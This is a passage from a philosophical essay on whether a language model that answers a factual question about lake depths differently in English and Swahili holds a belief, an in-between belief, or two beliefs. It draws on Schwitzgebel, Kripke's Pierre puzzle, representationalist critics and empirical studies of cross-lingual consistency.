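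Two reliable, conflicting answers need not come from two separate stores. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) examined how models keep track of what a character in a story believes when the character is wrong. Suppose Juma thinks his keys are in a drawer, but they are really in a coat. A model can correctly answer both where Juma thinks they are and where they really are. The study found a common slot for values such as "drawer", and a separate mechanism, the router, that selects whether to read the value as belief or as reality. Researchers who examined only the slot would have missed the router. A may work differently, because the study concerns information in a prompt, while A's answers about the lakes depend on what it learned in training.

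Inspecting the network is less helpful for deciding what counts as a store. In an ordinary database, the records and the program that searches them are separate, so an engineer can check whether a record is missing or the search is faulty. In a neural network, the weights that contain what the model has learned are also used to retrieve it. Suppose researchers found that A's middle layers favour Baikal in both languages, and that in Swahili a later part of the network replaces it with Tanganyika. We could say that A has one belief and a faulty way of expressing it in Swahili. We could also say that the later part contains a second, false belief, since training put the information there and that information determines the answer.

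If that later part changes only A's answer to the direct question, "faulty expression" is the better description. If it also changes A's advice about how much cable to pack, it does much of what a representationalist expects of a belief, and the case that A stores two beliefs is much stronger.

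## Is the model in between believing and not believing?

An internal state can play only part of the role of a belief, and a subject's behaviour can fit a belief in some situations but not in others. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) argues that there may then be no yes-or-no answer to whether the subject believes something. The subject may instead have an *in-between belief*, where it isn't quite right to say either that they believe the claim or that they don't. Model A, which affirms in English that Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika and denies it in Swahili, looks like a good candidate.

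### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel starts from the *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with a trait or a belief. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person includes getting angry at small provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight. Being hot-tempered is just fitting this pattern well enough, and Schwitzgebel thinks believing something is much the same. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, though some matter more than others. Someone with all of the dispositions has the belief and someone with none lacks it, but many people are somewhere in between.

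How good the match must be depends on why we are asking. Suppose a child reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it, but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, we can say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620. In a conversation about the European settlement of America, saying so would be misleading. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, and only the best short description changes. Similarly, a teacher whose pupils will only use model A in English can reasonably say that it believes Baikal is deeper.

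Some departures from the stereotype are excusable and don't count against a belief. A man who believes there is beer in his fridge may deny it because he is stingy, or fail to say so because he doesn't understand the question. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule can identify every good excuse, but we tend to accept one when the departure occurs only in a narrow range of situations and the rest of the pattern is intact. A's denials would be excusable if it misunderstood the Swahili question, but otherwise they count against the belief.

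### The forgotten name and the divided professor

*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) retells Schwitzgebel's example of slowly forgetting a name. You have a university friend called Konstantin, whose name you can recall instantly. Twenty years later, you need some effort or a list of names to choose from, though you can still correct someone who gets the name slightly wrong. After another twenty years, you can no longer correct the mistake, but a vivid story about him might bring the name back. Any choice of the day you stopped believing that he was called Konstantin would be arbitrary.

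In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of term. She is more surprised when a black student says something insightful than when other students do, and her bias affects her grading. She hasn't forgotten anything, and she may know about her bias and be trying to change. If two students are discussing whether to take her class, it seems fair for one to say that she doesn't think black people are as smart as white people. If we want to know which side she will take in a debate, it is better to say that she thinks they are equally smart.

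Some philosophers hold that Juliet believes what she judges on reflection, and that her other reactions are mere habits. Others hold that her everyday reactions show what she believes. Neither view settles A's case, because both of A's answers are direct replies to a sincere question, and neither is clearly the more considered one. A is more like another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Tim, who is stubborn on weekdays and compliant at weekends. We can describe Tim without deciding whether he is a stubborn person.

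Darrell Rowbottom proposes that the degree of belief changes with the context. A would then be confident that Baikal is deeper whenever someone asked in English, and confident of the opposite whenever someone asked in Swahili. Schwitzgebel objects that this doesn't tell us what Juliet's attitude is while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. We can usually say what someone believes without knowing what they are doing at the moment. The proposal has the same problem with A between conversations, unless it includes a list of what A would say in each language, and then it is hard to distinguish from an access table.

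Schwitzgebel also applies his account to Pierre, a character invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Pierre says in English that London is ugly but denies it in French because he doesn't realise that "London" and "Londres" name the same city. His ignorance explains why he has only some of the dispositions of someone who believes that London is ugly. A's split is harder to explain this way, since the lakes have the same names in English and Swahili.

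### Why model A is not half-confident

In-between belief differs from a confidence of about 50 per cent. Model C, which answers yes about half the time in both languages, may well have that level of confidence. Schwitzgebel notes that people with low confidence tend to hesitate, qualify what they say, check before acting, and keep quiet if a mistake would be costly. Juliet does none of this when she argues for equality. If Model A has settled information in each language, we should not expect it to hesitate in either.

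Suppose a quiz gives one point for a right answer, deducts three for a wrong one, and gives nothing for passing. With confidence *p* in an answer, the expected score for answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, so answering is better than passing only if *p* is above 0.75. Suppose also that each model's confidence in each language roughly matches its frequency of answers, and that it tries to maximize its score. C's confidence is 0.55 in English and 0.50 in Swahili, so it should pass both times. A should answer both times, because it is 0.95 confident of Baikal in English and 0.90 confident of Tanganyika in Swahili. If we used A's overall frequency of 0.525 instead, we would wrongly predict that it passes.

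Schwitzgebel thinks low confidence is one way to partly match a stereotype, so C may also be in between. But C matches the stereotype weakly in both languages, whereas A matches it closely in one and hardly at all in the other.

### Five conditions for belief*

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel proposes five conditions for a model to have a belief\*, a notion of belief that leaves conscious feelings aside. The conditions are deliberately imprecise, as most descriptions of personality traits are. The 40 invented answers are enough to score A on some conditions but not on others.

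A model that believes* a claim would consistently affirm it, or say something equivalent, when directly asked. A does so in 19 of 20 English trials but only 2 of 20 Swahili ones, so it meets this condition only if we count English alone. To make the score depend less on two languages and one form of question, we would need to ask in other languages and use open questions, such as "Which of these lakes is deeper?"

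The model would also often bring up the claim when it was relevant to something else. The 40 trials don't show whether A does this, because every question was about the claim itself. We could ask A for a short guide to the world's great lakes, in English and in Swahili, and see which lake it describes as deeper without being asked to compare them.

A model that believed the claim would rarely deny it, deny anything that obviously follows from it, or say that it didn't know. A denies the claim in 19 of the 40 trials, though only one of those denials is in English. We can't tell from these trials how often the models would say they didn't know, because every answer was a plain yes or no. Letting them say "I'm not sure" would probably change C's answers much more than A's. We should also ask about consequences of the claim, such as whether Tanganyika is the shallower of the two.

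The next condition concerns inference. If the claim and the model's other beliefs* together imply something that matters to what it is about to write, it will commonly draw the conclusion, or enter a state that makes it more likely to do so later. Suppose we tell A that a submersible can reach the bottom of only one of the two lakes and ask which one. If Baikal is deeper, the answer must be Tanganyika. Combined with the direct question, this can reveal what guides A's Swahili answers:

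| What guides the answers | "Which lake is deeper?" | "Which bottom can the submersible reach?" |
|---|---|---|
| Information that Baikal is deeper | Baikal | Tanganyika |
| Information that Tanganyika is deeper | Tanganyika | Baikal |
| A habit of naming Tanganyika | Tanganyika | Tanganyika |

A model with the habit would get the submersible question right by luck. Its two answers contradict each other, so it would be a poor candidate for having a belief* in either claim, even if it reliably named Tanganyika.

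Finally, these dispositions should be fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against the claim. A's answers are stable from one conversation to the next within each language, but changing the language reverses them, even though the language of a question is not evidence about a lake's depth. We don't know how A would respond if a user simply insisted that it was wrong, or switched from English to Swahili mid-conversation, though both would be easy to test.

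### How steady are the models now?

Schwitzgebel's own examples of models that failed the conditions date from March 2025. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes rated waffles better than eggs and sometimes the reverse. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then counted along the row and changed its answer to cobalt. He judged that models did not generally meet the conditions but came close for common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France. In both examples the model's answers waver, so they resemble C more than A.

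Models have improved a lot since then, but even the best can get a question right once and wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four related questions. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8 per cent.

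Occasional slips can account for much of this fall. If tries are independent, a model with a 97 per cent chance of being right on each one will be right four times in a row only 89 per cent of the time. Also, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the results don't show that models waver this much on simple facts. Still, they illustrate why a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model meets the first of Schwitzgebel's conditions.

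A model may also support two claims equally strongly, but hold on to one of them much more firmly when it considers other things. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. To measure this, they take all the other claims in a test set that the model does not reject, and calculate the share that leave its support for the original claim above a threshold:

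stability of P = (number of claims *x* for which Pr(P given *x*) > *t*) / (number of claims *x*)

Here *t* is the threshold for belief. If there are 200 other claims that a model does not reject, and its support for P stays above *t* given each of 150 of them, the stability of P is 0.75. The researchers estimate the probabilities with a probe that reads the model's activations and sorts statements into true, false and neither. They estimate the conditional probabilities by applying a probe to sentences of the form "Given *x*, P".

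They tested 12 openly available models, released between February 2024 and March 2025, on city locations, the uses of medicines, and definitions of words. How strongly a model supported a claim typically explained less than half of the variation in stability. Average stability was highest for city locations, at 0.88 for the median model, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions. To see whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers paired more stable claims with less stable ones that the model supported about equally, then challenged its answer to each claim three times. Support for the less stable claim moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was clearly distinguishable from chance in only 11 of them. In one combination, support for the more stable claim clearly moved more.

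This measure could give A a high score in both languages, because its English belief and its contrary Swahili belief might each survive everything else it accepts in the same language. To detect the division, researchers would have to combine the languages, for example by measuring support for the English claim given a Swahili sentence about the lakes. A high score also wouldn't mean that a belief was true, as Dies and colleagues point out, since a false belief that resists all the evidence is also very stable.

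*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tests more directly how models respond to pressure without evidence. It used five claims that ought to be especially secure, such as that the Earth is not flat and that 2 + 2 = 4. Models were challenged with a series of 20 moves, including appeals to friendship and arguments that a language model can't know anything. A model counted as giving way if it accepted the false claim or suspended judgement. All eight models tested in October 2025 eventually gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Their eight successors, tested in February 2026, resisted appeals to friendship better, but arguments about the limits of their knowledge still worked.

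The challenges contained no evidence against the particular claims, so giving way to them counts against a model meeting the stability condition. But the test was severe, because the researchers ran each conversation five times and recorded a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in even one run. They did not test people, some of whom might also give way after 20 rounds of philosophical argument. All the conversations were in English, so they don't show whether models hold out as well in other languages. If A defended Baikal against such pressure in English and Tanganyika in Swahili, its denials would look much less like a momentary slip.

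### Does model A fail the conditions or meet them twice?

We could describe A as a model that fails the conditions for belief*, or as one that meets them once for each of two contradictory claims. The answers to direct questions bear on both descriptions:

| Claim | Trials counted | Affirms | Denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baikal is deeper | English | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Baikal is not deeper | Swahili | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
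| Baikal is deeper | Both languages | 21 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Baikal is not deeper | Both languages | 19 of 40 | 21 of 40 |

No model could meet the conditions for believing* both that Baikal is deeper and the opposite over the same set of questions. It would have to answer that Baikal is deeper consistently to believe* the first claim, but only rarely to believe* the second. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel similarly rejects flatly contradictory beliefs because nobody's dispositions can closely match two conflicting stereotypes. Model A can meet both sets of conditions only if we score each language separately.

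The conditions don't require that. Asking in Swahili is a direct way to ask about a lake, and a denial in Swahili is still a denial. So A fails the conditions, as Schwitzgebel states them, for both claims. But A has about half of the dispositions that belong to each belief*, so it doesn't simply lack them, as a model that had never encountered either lake would. That is a good reason to call it in between.

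Scoring the languages separately can still be useful, because we can pick out the English questions without looking at the answers. If we could count only the conversations in which a model said yes, even C would pass. Saying "A believes* in English that Baikal is deeper" is like saying that Tim is stubborn on weekdays. This is true, and useful to someone who is meeting him on Tuesday, but it doesn't follow that Tim is both a stubborn person and a compliant one.

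Schwitzgebel recommends ascribing a belief* when the ascription is good enough for the purpose, which allows for either kind of report. A Swahili-speaking school needs to know that A will treat Tanganyika as the deeper lake in its lessons, while a company choosing one model for customers worldwide needs to know that A has no steady view. Separate scores would be more than a convenience if the English-speaking and Swahili-speaking A were two believers, but the conditions don't specify how to count believers.

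### Do stored representations explain the hard cases?

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) think that cases like these seem to have no answer only because the descriptions leave out too much. If you can't recall Konstantin's name, you may have lost the stored representation or you may be unable to reach it. Access can also be easy or take effort, and be possible in many situations or only a few. Further tests could distinguish these possibilities, so the difficulty of answering from a short story doesn't show that there is no answer.

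They explain Juliet's behaviour by saying that she stores egalitarian and racist beliefs in separate fragments. Her speech and conscious planning draw on the egalitarian beliefs, and many of her automatic reactions draw on the racist ones. Schwitzgebel objects that saying she believes both adds nothing, but they reply that we learn something from it about how her mind is organised. Mandelbaum later developed this idea with Bendaña into the storage account.

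The 40 answers do leave A underdescribed. Tests of inference, stability and unprompted use might show that A's Swahili denials are an isolated quirk. A would then be quite a good match for the stereotype for believing that Baikal is deeper. But the tests might equally show that A is divided in everything it does. The extra information would then make the case clearer, but A would still be just as much in between believing and not believing.

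Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that dispositions can't provide the causal explanations that a science of belief needs. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and a disposition to say "Baikal" produces nothing until something happens inside the model. They think that the events that cause behavior in people involve mental representations. They similarly complain that accounts of fragmentation that don't describe how information is stored, such as Elga and Rayo's, sound like "just a restatement, and not an explanation, of the data".

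Schwitzgebel replies that we can explain things by their dispositions, as when we say a glass broke because it was fragile. He doesn't object to studying the mechanisms underlying belief, but the result would be a science of human or mammalian minds. He thinks a general account of belief shouldn't depend on the details of one kind of mind, and should also cover aliens like Rudolfo, the tax lawyer.

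He also thinks the idea of stored beliefs raises questions that may have no good answer. *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) calls one of these the problem of tacit belief. Model A might store the sentence-like claim that Baikal is deeper than Tanganyika, or that Tanganyika is shallower than Baikal, or that Baikal is the deepest lake in the world. Or it might store only the two depths and compare them when someone asks. Any of these could produce the same English answers, and it isn't obvious that A's belief about the lakes should depend on which one A uses.

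Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum regard such questions as empirical. People who have stored the belief that there are eight planets should generally confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, which they have to work out. Response times would be less useful for a language model, because it passes every token through the same series of layers. Researchers could instead look at how early in that series the answer appears, and whether the answer depends on the two depths. This might show whether A retrieves the comparison or calculates it, but it would be less help in deciding whether A already believes a comparison that it reliably calculates when needed.

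### Do factual beliefs have stereotypes?

Moore and Botterill agree with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum about representations, but they think "in-between belief" groups together several kinds of conditions that need different explanations. In their view, someone who struggles to recall Konstantin's name has trouble retrieving a stored representation, while Juliet has a conscious belief in tension with an unconscious state. Of their cases, Antonio's is the closest to model A. He feels sure in church that there is a higher power, but does not defend religious belief in debates. They think he has conflicting beliefs, and the situation determines which of them guides him.

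Moore and Botterill also deny that representationalism requires a yes-or-no answer in every case. A representation may guide many kinds of behaviour or only a few, and may do so every day or once in a lifetime. They see no need for a rule about exactly how much influence makes it a belief. Their view is therefore closer to Schwitzgebel's than their title suggests. Both sides can say that it is indeterminate what A believes overall, though Moore and Botterill think the deeper facts about A's representations explain why.

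Moore and Botterill's main objection is that most beliefs don't have stereotypes. What people do because of a belief depends on what else they believe and want. Socrates believed that his cup contained hemlock and drank from it anyway. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning may jump out of bed or go back to sleep. Historical or theoretical beliefs, such as that Napoleon died on St Helena, produce hardly any typical behaviour. At best, people who hold such a belief will say so if they want to be informative. Moore and Botterill regard this quiz-game stereotype as much too thin to constitute the belief.

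The claim about Lake Baikal is a belief of this kind. If its stereotype consists only of answers to direct questions, the 40 trials have already sampled most of it, and little is left for A to match or fail to match. The conditions for belief* partly answer this objection, because they also require the model to use the claim in other tasks and draw conclusions from it. Those requirements apply to obscure facts as well as to beer in the fridge. Differences in desire also matter less for chatbots than for people, because a chatbot usually tries to give an informative answer.

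In the case of Socrates, Schwitzgebel includes in the stereotype what a believer would do given unusual desires. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear them to put off an unwanted suitor, and the tendency to do so in those circumstances is part of finding them hideous. Moore and Botterill would say that this makes the list of dispositions endless, and that we can extend it only because we already understand the content of the belief. Schwitzgebel accepts that the list is endless, but thinks ordinary speakers can extend it well enough when they need to, as they can for personality traits. The disagreement is about whether our grasp of the content explains the pattern of dispositions or comes from it, and tests of A's answers can't settle that.

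### Is there anything left to report?

Model B, which denies in English that Baikal is deeper and affirms it in Swahili, is in between in exactly the same sense as A. C and the person who has half forgotten Konstantin's name may be too. "In between" is therefore a weak description of what a model will do, because a Swahili speaker can't use it to choose among the models. The example of the two witnesses showed the same weakness in "believes both".

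Schwitzgebel can accept this, because he uses "in between" to warn that a simple report of belief would mislead, not as a full description. He thinks we should then describe the subject's dispositions in detail. A detailed description would distinguish A from B, but it would look very much like an access table. To this, Schwitzgebel adds the claim, in his 2002 paper, that once we have made all the relevant dispositions clear, there are "no further facts to report".

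Schwitzgebel means that there are no further facts about what the subject believes. We can still ask why the dispositions don't fit together, and he says that his account invites such research. Suppose two networks behave exactly like A in every situation. The first has separate stores of information for English and Swahili, while the second has a single record of Baikal as the deeper lake and a fault that reverses it in Swahili. Schwitzgebel's account implies that both networks believe the same things to the same extent, whereas for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum the first has two contradictory beliefs and the second may have only one. The difference would matter to an engineer who wanted to correct the Swahili answers, but not to someone who only uses the networks.

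Describing dispositions one by one is practical only if most claims don't require it. Schwitzgebel concedes that stereotypes would be of little use if most cases were divided, since we could no longer infer one disposition from another. The models in the *Fair Fact-Checking* test usually kept their correct English verdicts in another language, so a report based on their English answers would be a fair guide to their answers in other languages. It would be a much poorer guide for OLMo-2, which rarely answered a PolyFact question correctly in all twelve languages.

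## Is there one believer, and one proposition, in both languages?

Every account of divided belief so far assumes that a single subject, model A, both affirms and denies a single claim, that Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika. But the English and Swahili questions might express different claims, in which case A's answers need not conflict. Or the answers might come from two believers that share a network, or from no believer if A only imitates what speakers of each language tend to say.

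### Pierre and the two names of London

In Kripke's *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979), Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, hears about a beautiful city called Londres, and says, "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to a run-down part of London and learns English from his neighbours without translating it into French. He doesn't realise that London is the city he calls Londres, and he says, "London is not pretty."

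Kripke derives a contradiction from two principles that we rely on whenever we report the beliefs of people who speak another language. According to *disquotation*, a normal speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence, after reflection, believes what it says. According to *translation*, if a sentence is true in one language, any translation of it into another language is also true. The argument runs as follows:

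1. Pierre sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie", so by disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
2. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
3. Pierre sincerely assents to "London is not pretty", so by disquotation in English, he believes that London is not pretty.
4. Pierre therefore has contradictory beliefs.

The conclusion seems unfair, because Pierre could be a brilliant logician and still have no way to discover his mistake by reasoning. As Kripke puts it, he "lacks information, not logical acumen". A stronger version of disquotation adds that a speaker who isn't holding anything back believes a claim only if he is disposed to assent to it. Pierre won't assent to "London is pretty", so on this version we contradict ourselves by saying both that he believes London is pretty and that he doesn't.

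Denying Pierre one of the two beliefs doesn't help. He hasn't changed his mind about anything he says in French. If an electric shock wiped out his French and everything he learned in France, he would be just like his neighbours, who plainly believe that London isn't pretty. Kripke thinks that losing memories can't give anyone a new belief, and concludes that Pierre had this one before the shock. We could argue in the same way that A's Swahili answer expresses a belief, by imagining further training that erased everything A had learned from English. But forgetting can produce a belief by removing the reasons against it. A dispositionalist could say that Pierre's dispositions only partly match the belief before the shock and fully match it afterwards.

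Kripke offers no solution, and he warns that we can describe Pierre's situation completely by listing the sentences he accepts without learning whether he believes that London is pretty. The same is true of an access table for model A. Some philosophers are content with such a description. Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science*, hold that Pierre has two separate mental representations of one city, and that we needn't decide whether either amounts to "the belief that London is pretty". Graeme Forbes, in a 1994 reply listed by the Logic Museum, argues that the puzzle is only about how other people should report a confused person's beliefs.

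### Does the model know that the names match?

A language model could be in Pierre's position. It might have learned some facts about a city from English texts and others from Japanese texts, without connecting the city's English name to its Japanese one. If it then answered "yes" in English and "no" in Japanese, its answers would be about what it treats as two different cities. Such failures are most likely where the names look different. Ai and colleagues found that for two of the three kinds of model they tested, a difference in script reduced consistency more than a difference in region or language family.

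Kripke's examples show that two simple checks are not enough to show that a model hasn't mistaken one thing for two. The first is whether the model describes the city in the same way under both names. Pierre could learn that Londres is the capital of Angleterre and that London is the capital of England, and conclude that there are two countries as well as two cities. The second is whether the names are the same. Kripke's Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and a Polish politician called Paderewski, and wrongly assumes that they are different people. So the shared name "Baikal" in English and Swahili makes a mix-up much less likely but doesn't quite rule it out.

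A better check is whether the model can combine information across the names. Suppose Pierre accepts in French that if New York is pretty, so is Londres, and accepts in English that London is not pretty. He can't conclude that New York isn't pretty. A researcher could give a model two invented premises of this kind, one in each language, and ask what follows. Passing would show that the model can connect the names when both appear in the prompt. It might still fail to connect them when recalling what it learned in training, since Howe and Wingate's models translated almost perfectly between vocabularies they had learned largely separately.

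The most direct test is to tell the model that the names match and ask again. The philosopher Laurence Goldstein (2009), in *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, thinks that a wise Pierre would reproach himself for jumping to conclusions when he learned that both names refer to the same city. Whether or not he did, he would have to give up one of his opinions. If a model's answers converge once it has the English name, as they did for some of Liu and colleagues' Japanese questions, they probably differed because the model hadn't connected the names. If A still denies that Baikal is deeper after being told exactly which lakes the question is about, its case isn't like Pierre's.

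### Do the words mean the same?

Even when a model matches the names correctly, the questions it is asked in two languages can differ, because the other words may differ in meaning. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, discuss someone who has never skied but has studied skiing from textbooks and videos. In an earlier survey by Mizumoto, 68 per cent of Japanese speakers said that this person knows how to ski, compared with 19 per cent of English speakers. When the case was someone who acquires the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training, 79 per cent of English speakers but only 17 per cent of Japanese speakers agreed that the person had the know-how.

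Bad translation doesn't seem to explain the different answers, since DeepL and ChatGPT both translated the usual English phrase into the usual Japanese one and back. A general cultural difference also seems unlikely, because it would have to push the answers strongly in opposite directions in the two cases. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that the phrases express different concepts, so a true English sentence can have a standard Japanese translation that is false. If so, the standard translation violates Kripke's second principle, and we can't use it to show that anyone has contradicted themselves.

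The researchers put these cases and two similar ones to chatbots in 2024. They also tested GPT-4o, the model behind two of the chatbots, on a cycling case based on the singing one. At the lower of two randomness settings, all 20 of GPT-4o's English answers said that the person knew how to ride, and none of its 20 Japanese answers did. That split is even sharper than model A's. But if the two phrases differ in meaning, as the survey suggests, GPT-4o may have been right in both languages.

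Even the word "yes" can mean different things in different languages. A Japanese speaker who answers *hai* ("yes") to a neutral question of the form "Do you not agree?" confirms that they do not agree. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* compared the opening word of models' replies, interpreted by a fixed rule, with the judgment expressed by the whole sentence. The two conflicted in 3.3 per cent of replies to plain questions and 31.3 per cent of replies to negative ones. A researcher who counted only the opening words would therefore record many contradictions that are not in the full replies.

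The question about the lakes needs the same care, because the Swahili adjective *-refu* can mean long or tall as well as deep, and Tanganyika is the longer of the two lakes. A model that took the question to be about length would be right to answer Tanganyika every time. To rule this out, we could ask which lake has the greater *kina* (depth), or how much cable it takes to reach the bottom of each. Suppose A still answers Tanganyika.

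### Polyglots or multitudes?

Even if both questions are about the same claim, the answers might not come from the same believer. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) contrasts two hypotheses. The *polyglot hypothesis* is that a model gives the same answer in every language, like one person who speaks them all. The *multitude hypothesis* is that its answer depends on the language, as if it contained many monolingual models with different values.

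The researchers used questions from the European Values Study, which human translators had already put into eight languages. The models rated their agreement with statements such as that work is a duty towards society. More than 30 openly available models answered ten questions, and the seven most consistent answered another 14. The researchers used all 120 orders of the five answers, two kinds of symbol to label them and three different last characters for the prompt. Across the eight languages, each model was given every question in 5,760 versions.

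Labat and colleagues then measured how much the language reveals about the answer, using *mutual information*:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

H(R) is the uncertainty about the response R, in bits, and H(R | L) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the language L. For two languages sampled equally, the difference between them is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance, so it is about 0.62 bits for model A and almost zero for model C. For the seven real models, knowing the language reduced the uncertainty by between 0.19 and 0.35 bits on average, roughly a sixth to a third of the uncertainty about whether they would agree, disagree or stay neutral. After a correction for the number of options, language mattered more than answer order, symbols or final characters.

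Neither hypothesis fits all the questions. In every language, every model disagreed with the statement that employers should favour men over women when jobs are scarce. But when Llama 3.1 70B was asked whether work should come before spare time, its most common answer was to agree in two languages, stay neutral in three and disagree in three. The other questions whose answers varied most between languages were about whether people need a job to develop their talents, and about duties to have children and to care for ailing parents. Labat and colleagues suspect that training models to avoid harmful replies produced the consensus on topics such as discrimination but didn't affect other values.

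Later systems still show some of this. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* describes a small test in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generally rated homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower in Arabic, and religion higher. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* reports that a Mistral model voted yes on 17 per cent of Swiss proposals in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42 per cent of the Romansh questions. But shifts like these can occur without a separate outlook for each language. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models in 14 languages while they played characters with different politics. Changing the language moved the characters' positions on a political map but usually didn't change which characters were close to each other, so the models were probably using the same map in every language.

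These results may not carry over to facts. Labat and colleagues deliberately left out factual questions and don't know whether models answer them in the same way as questions about values. Factual answers may differ less between languages because developers train models to be accurate, which pushes answers in all languages towards the same target. No such target exists for the importance of spare time, and the language of a question may also be a reasonable clue to which values the user has in mind. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) offers some support for this difference. It tested 12 models in English and four languages of Spain on questions that invite popular misconceptions, and found a smaller gap in truthfulness between languages than the researchers had expected.

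Similar accuracy in two languages doesn't prove that one believer is answering, though. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) points out that a model with equal scores in both languages can fail on different questions in each. Agreement on true answers doesn't prove much either, since two good encyclopedias will list the same capital for France even if neither was copied from the other.

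Shared mistakes are stronger evidence that answers in two languages have a common source. Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of four-option questions wrong in English and 30 per cent wrong in Swahili. If the errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, it would choose the same wrong option in both languages on only 2 per cent of questions (0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 3). A rate of 10 per cent would suggest a common source, provided that unrelated models didn't choose the same wrong options just as often.

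### Does the model only imitate speakers?

Perhaps A has no view about the lakes and merely produces what a typical writer in each language would say. This suspicion is natural because the basic training task rewards a model for predicting human text. If it is right, Kripke's argument can't begin for A, because A would be acting, and Kripke includes the word "sincerely" in disquotation partly to exclude acting.

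*Same Judgment, Different Yes* found evidence against the simplest version of this view, on which two models answering in Japanese should resemble each other more than either resembles itself in English. When the models judged moral stories by choosing between two statements, the average correlation was 0.88 between one model's judgments in two languages and 0.81 between two models' judgments in the same language. The researchers then subtracted each language's average judgment of each story to isolate what was distinctive about each model. For 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the closest match was the same model in another language, compared with about five expected by chance. The number of such matches fell to 15 when the models answered in their own words.

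This is good evidence against pure imitation, but it doesn't show that the models have beliefs. A trait can stay the same across roles without being a belief, as an impressionist's lisp might. The evidence also concerns moral judgments, and a model with a recognisable moral outlook could still repeat whatever claims about lakes appear in each language's texts.

The know-how study gives another reason for doubt. In all 20 Japanese trials, at both randomness settings, GPT-4o denied that the reader of skiing textbooks knows how to ski, although most Japanese speakers say the reader does. Of the four chatbots, only Copilot came close to the human pattern in both languages, so if the other three were imitating typical speakers, they did it poorly.

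The lower ratings in Arabic are what we would expect if the model were imitating Arabic speakers, but also if it had absorbed the attitudes in its Arabic texts. People also get most of their beliefs about distant lakes from others, and we don't conclude that they are only pretending. The important question is whether A can distinguish what Swahili speakers say from what is true. A researcher could test this by asking A in Swahili which lake is deeper and, separately, which lake most Swahili speakers would name. The test works best on claims that many speakers get wrong. If a model can report their mistake but doesn't repeat it when asked the plain question, it is doing more than imitating them.

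### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

The inside of the network may help where the answers are ambiguous. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal pattern that marks sentences as true or false and that a probe can read. They propose four criteria for calling such a pattern belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

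| Criterion | What it requires | Effect of a language-divergent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs | Little, if such answers are rare |
| Coherence | The marks are close to consistent, cover combinations of sentences, and survive rewording that keeps the meaning | A direct violation, if the two sentences mean the same and their marks differ |
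| Uniformity | One method of reading the marks works across subjects | Depends on whether that method also works across languages |
| Use | The model relies on the marks to decide what to write | A failure in Swahili, if the mark there favours Baikal and the answer is still Tanganyika |

Herrmann and Levinstein discuss uniformity across subjects such as cities and numbers, but it applies naturally to languages too. Suppose a probe scores true English sentences at about +2 and false ones at about −2. It gives the sentence about Baikal +2 in English and −2 in Swahili. We can't interpret the Swahili score until we know how the probe scores other Swahili sentences:

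- If it gives +2 to most Swahili truths, such as that Baikal is in Siberia, the same code works in both languages, and A marks the claim about depth as false in Swahili.
- If it gives −2 to Swahili truths and +2 to falsehoods, the code is reversed, and A marks the claim as true in both languages.
- If its Swahili scores show no pattern, it can't read A's Swahili at all, and A may keep track of truth there in some other way or not at all.

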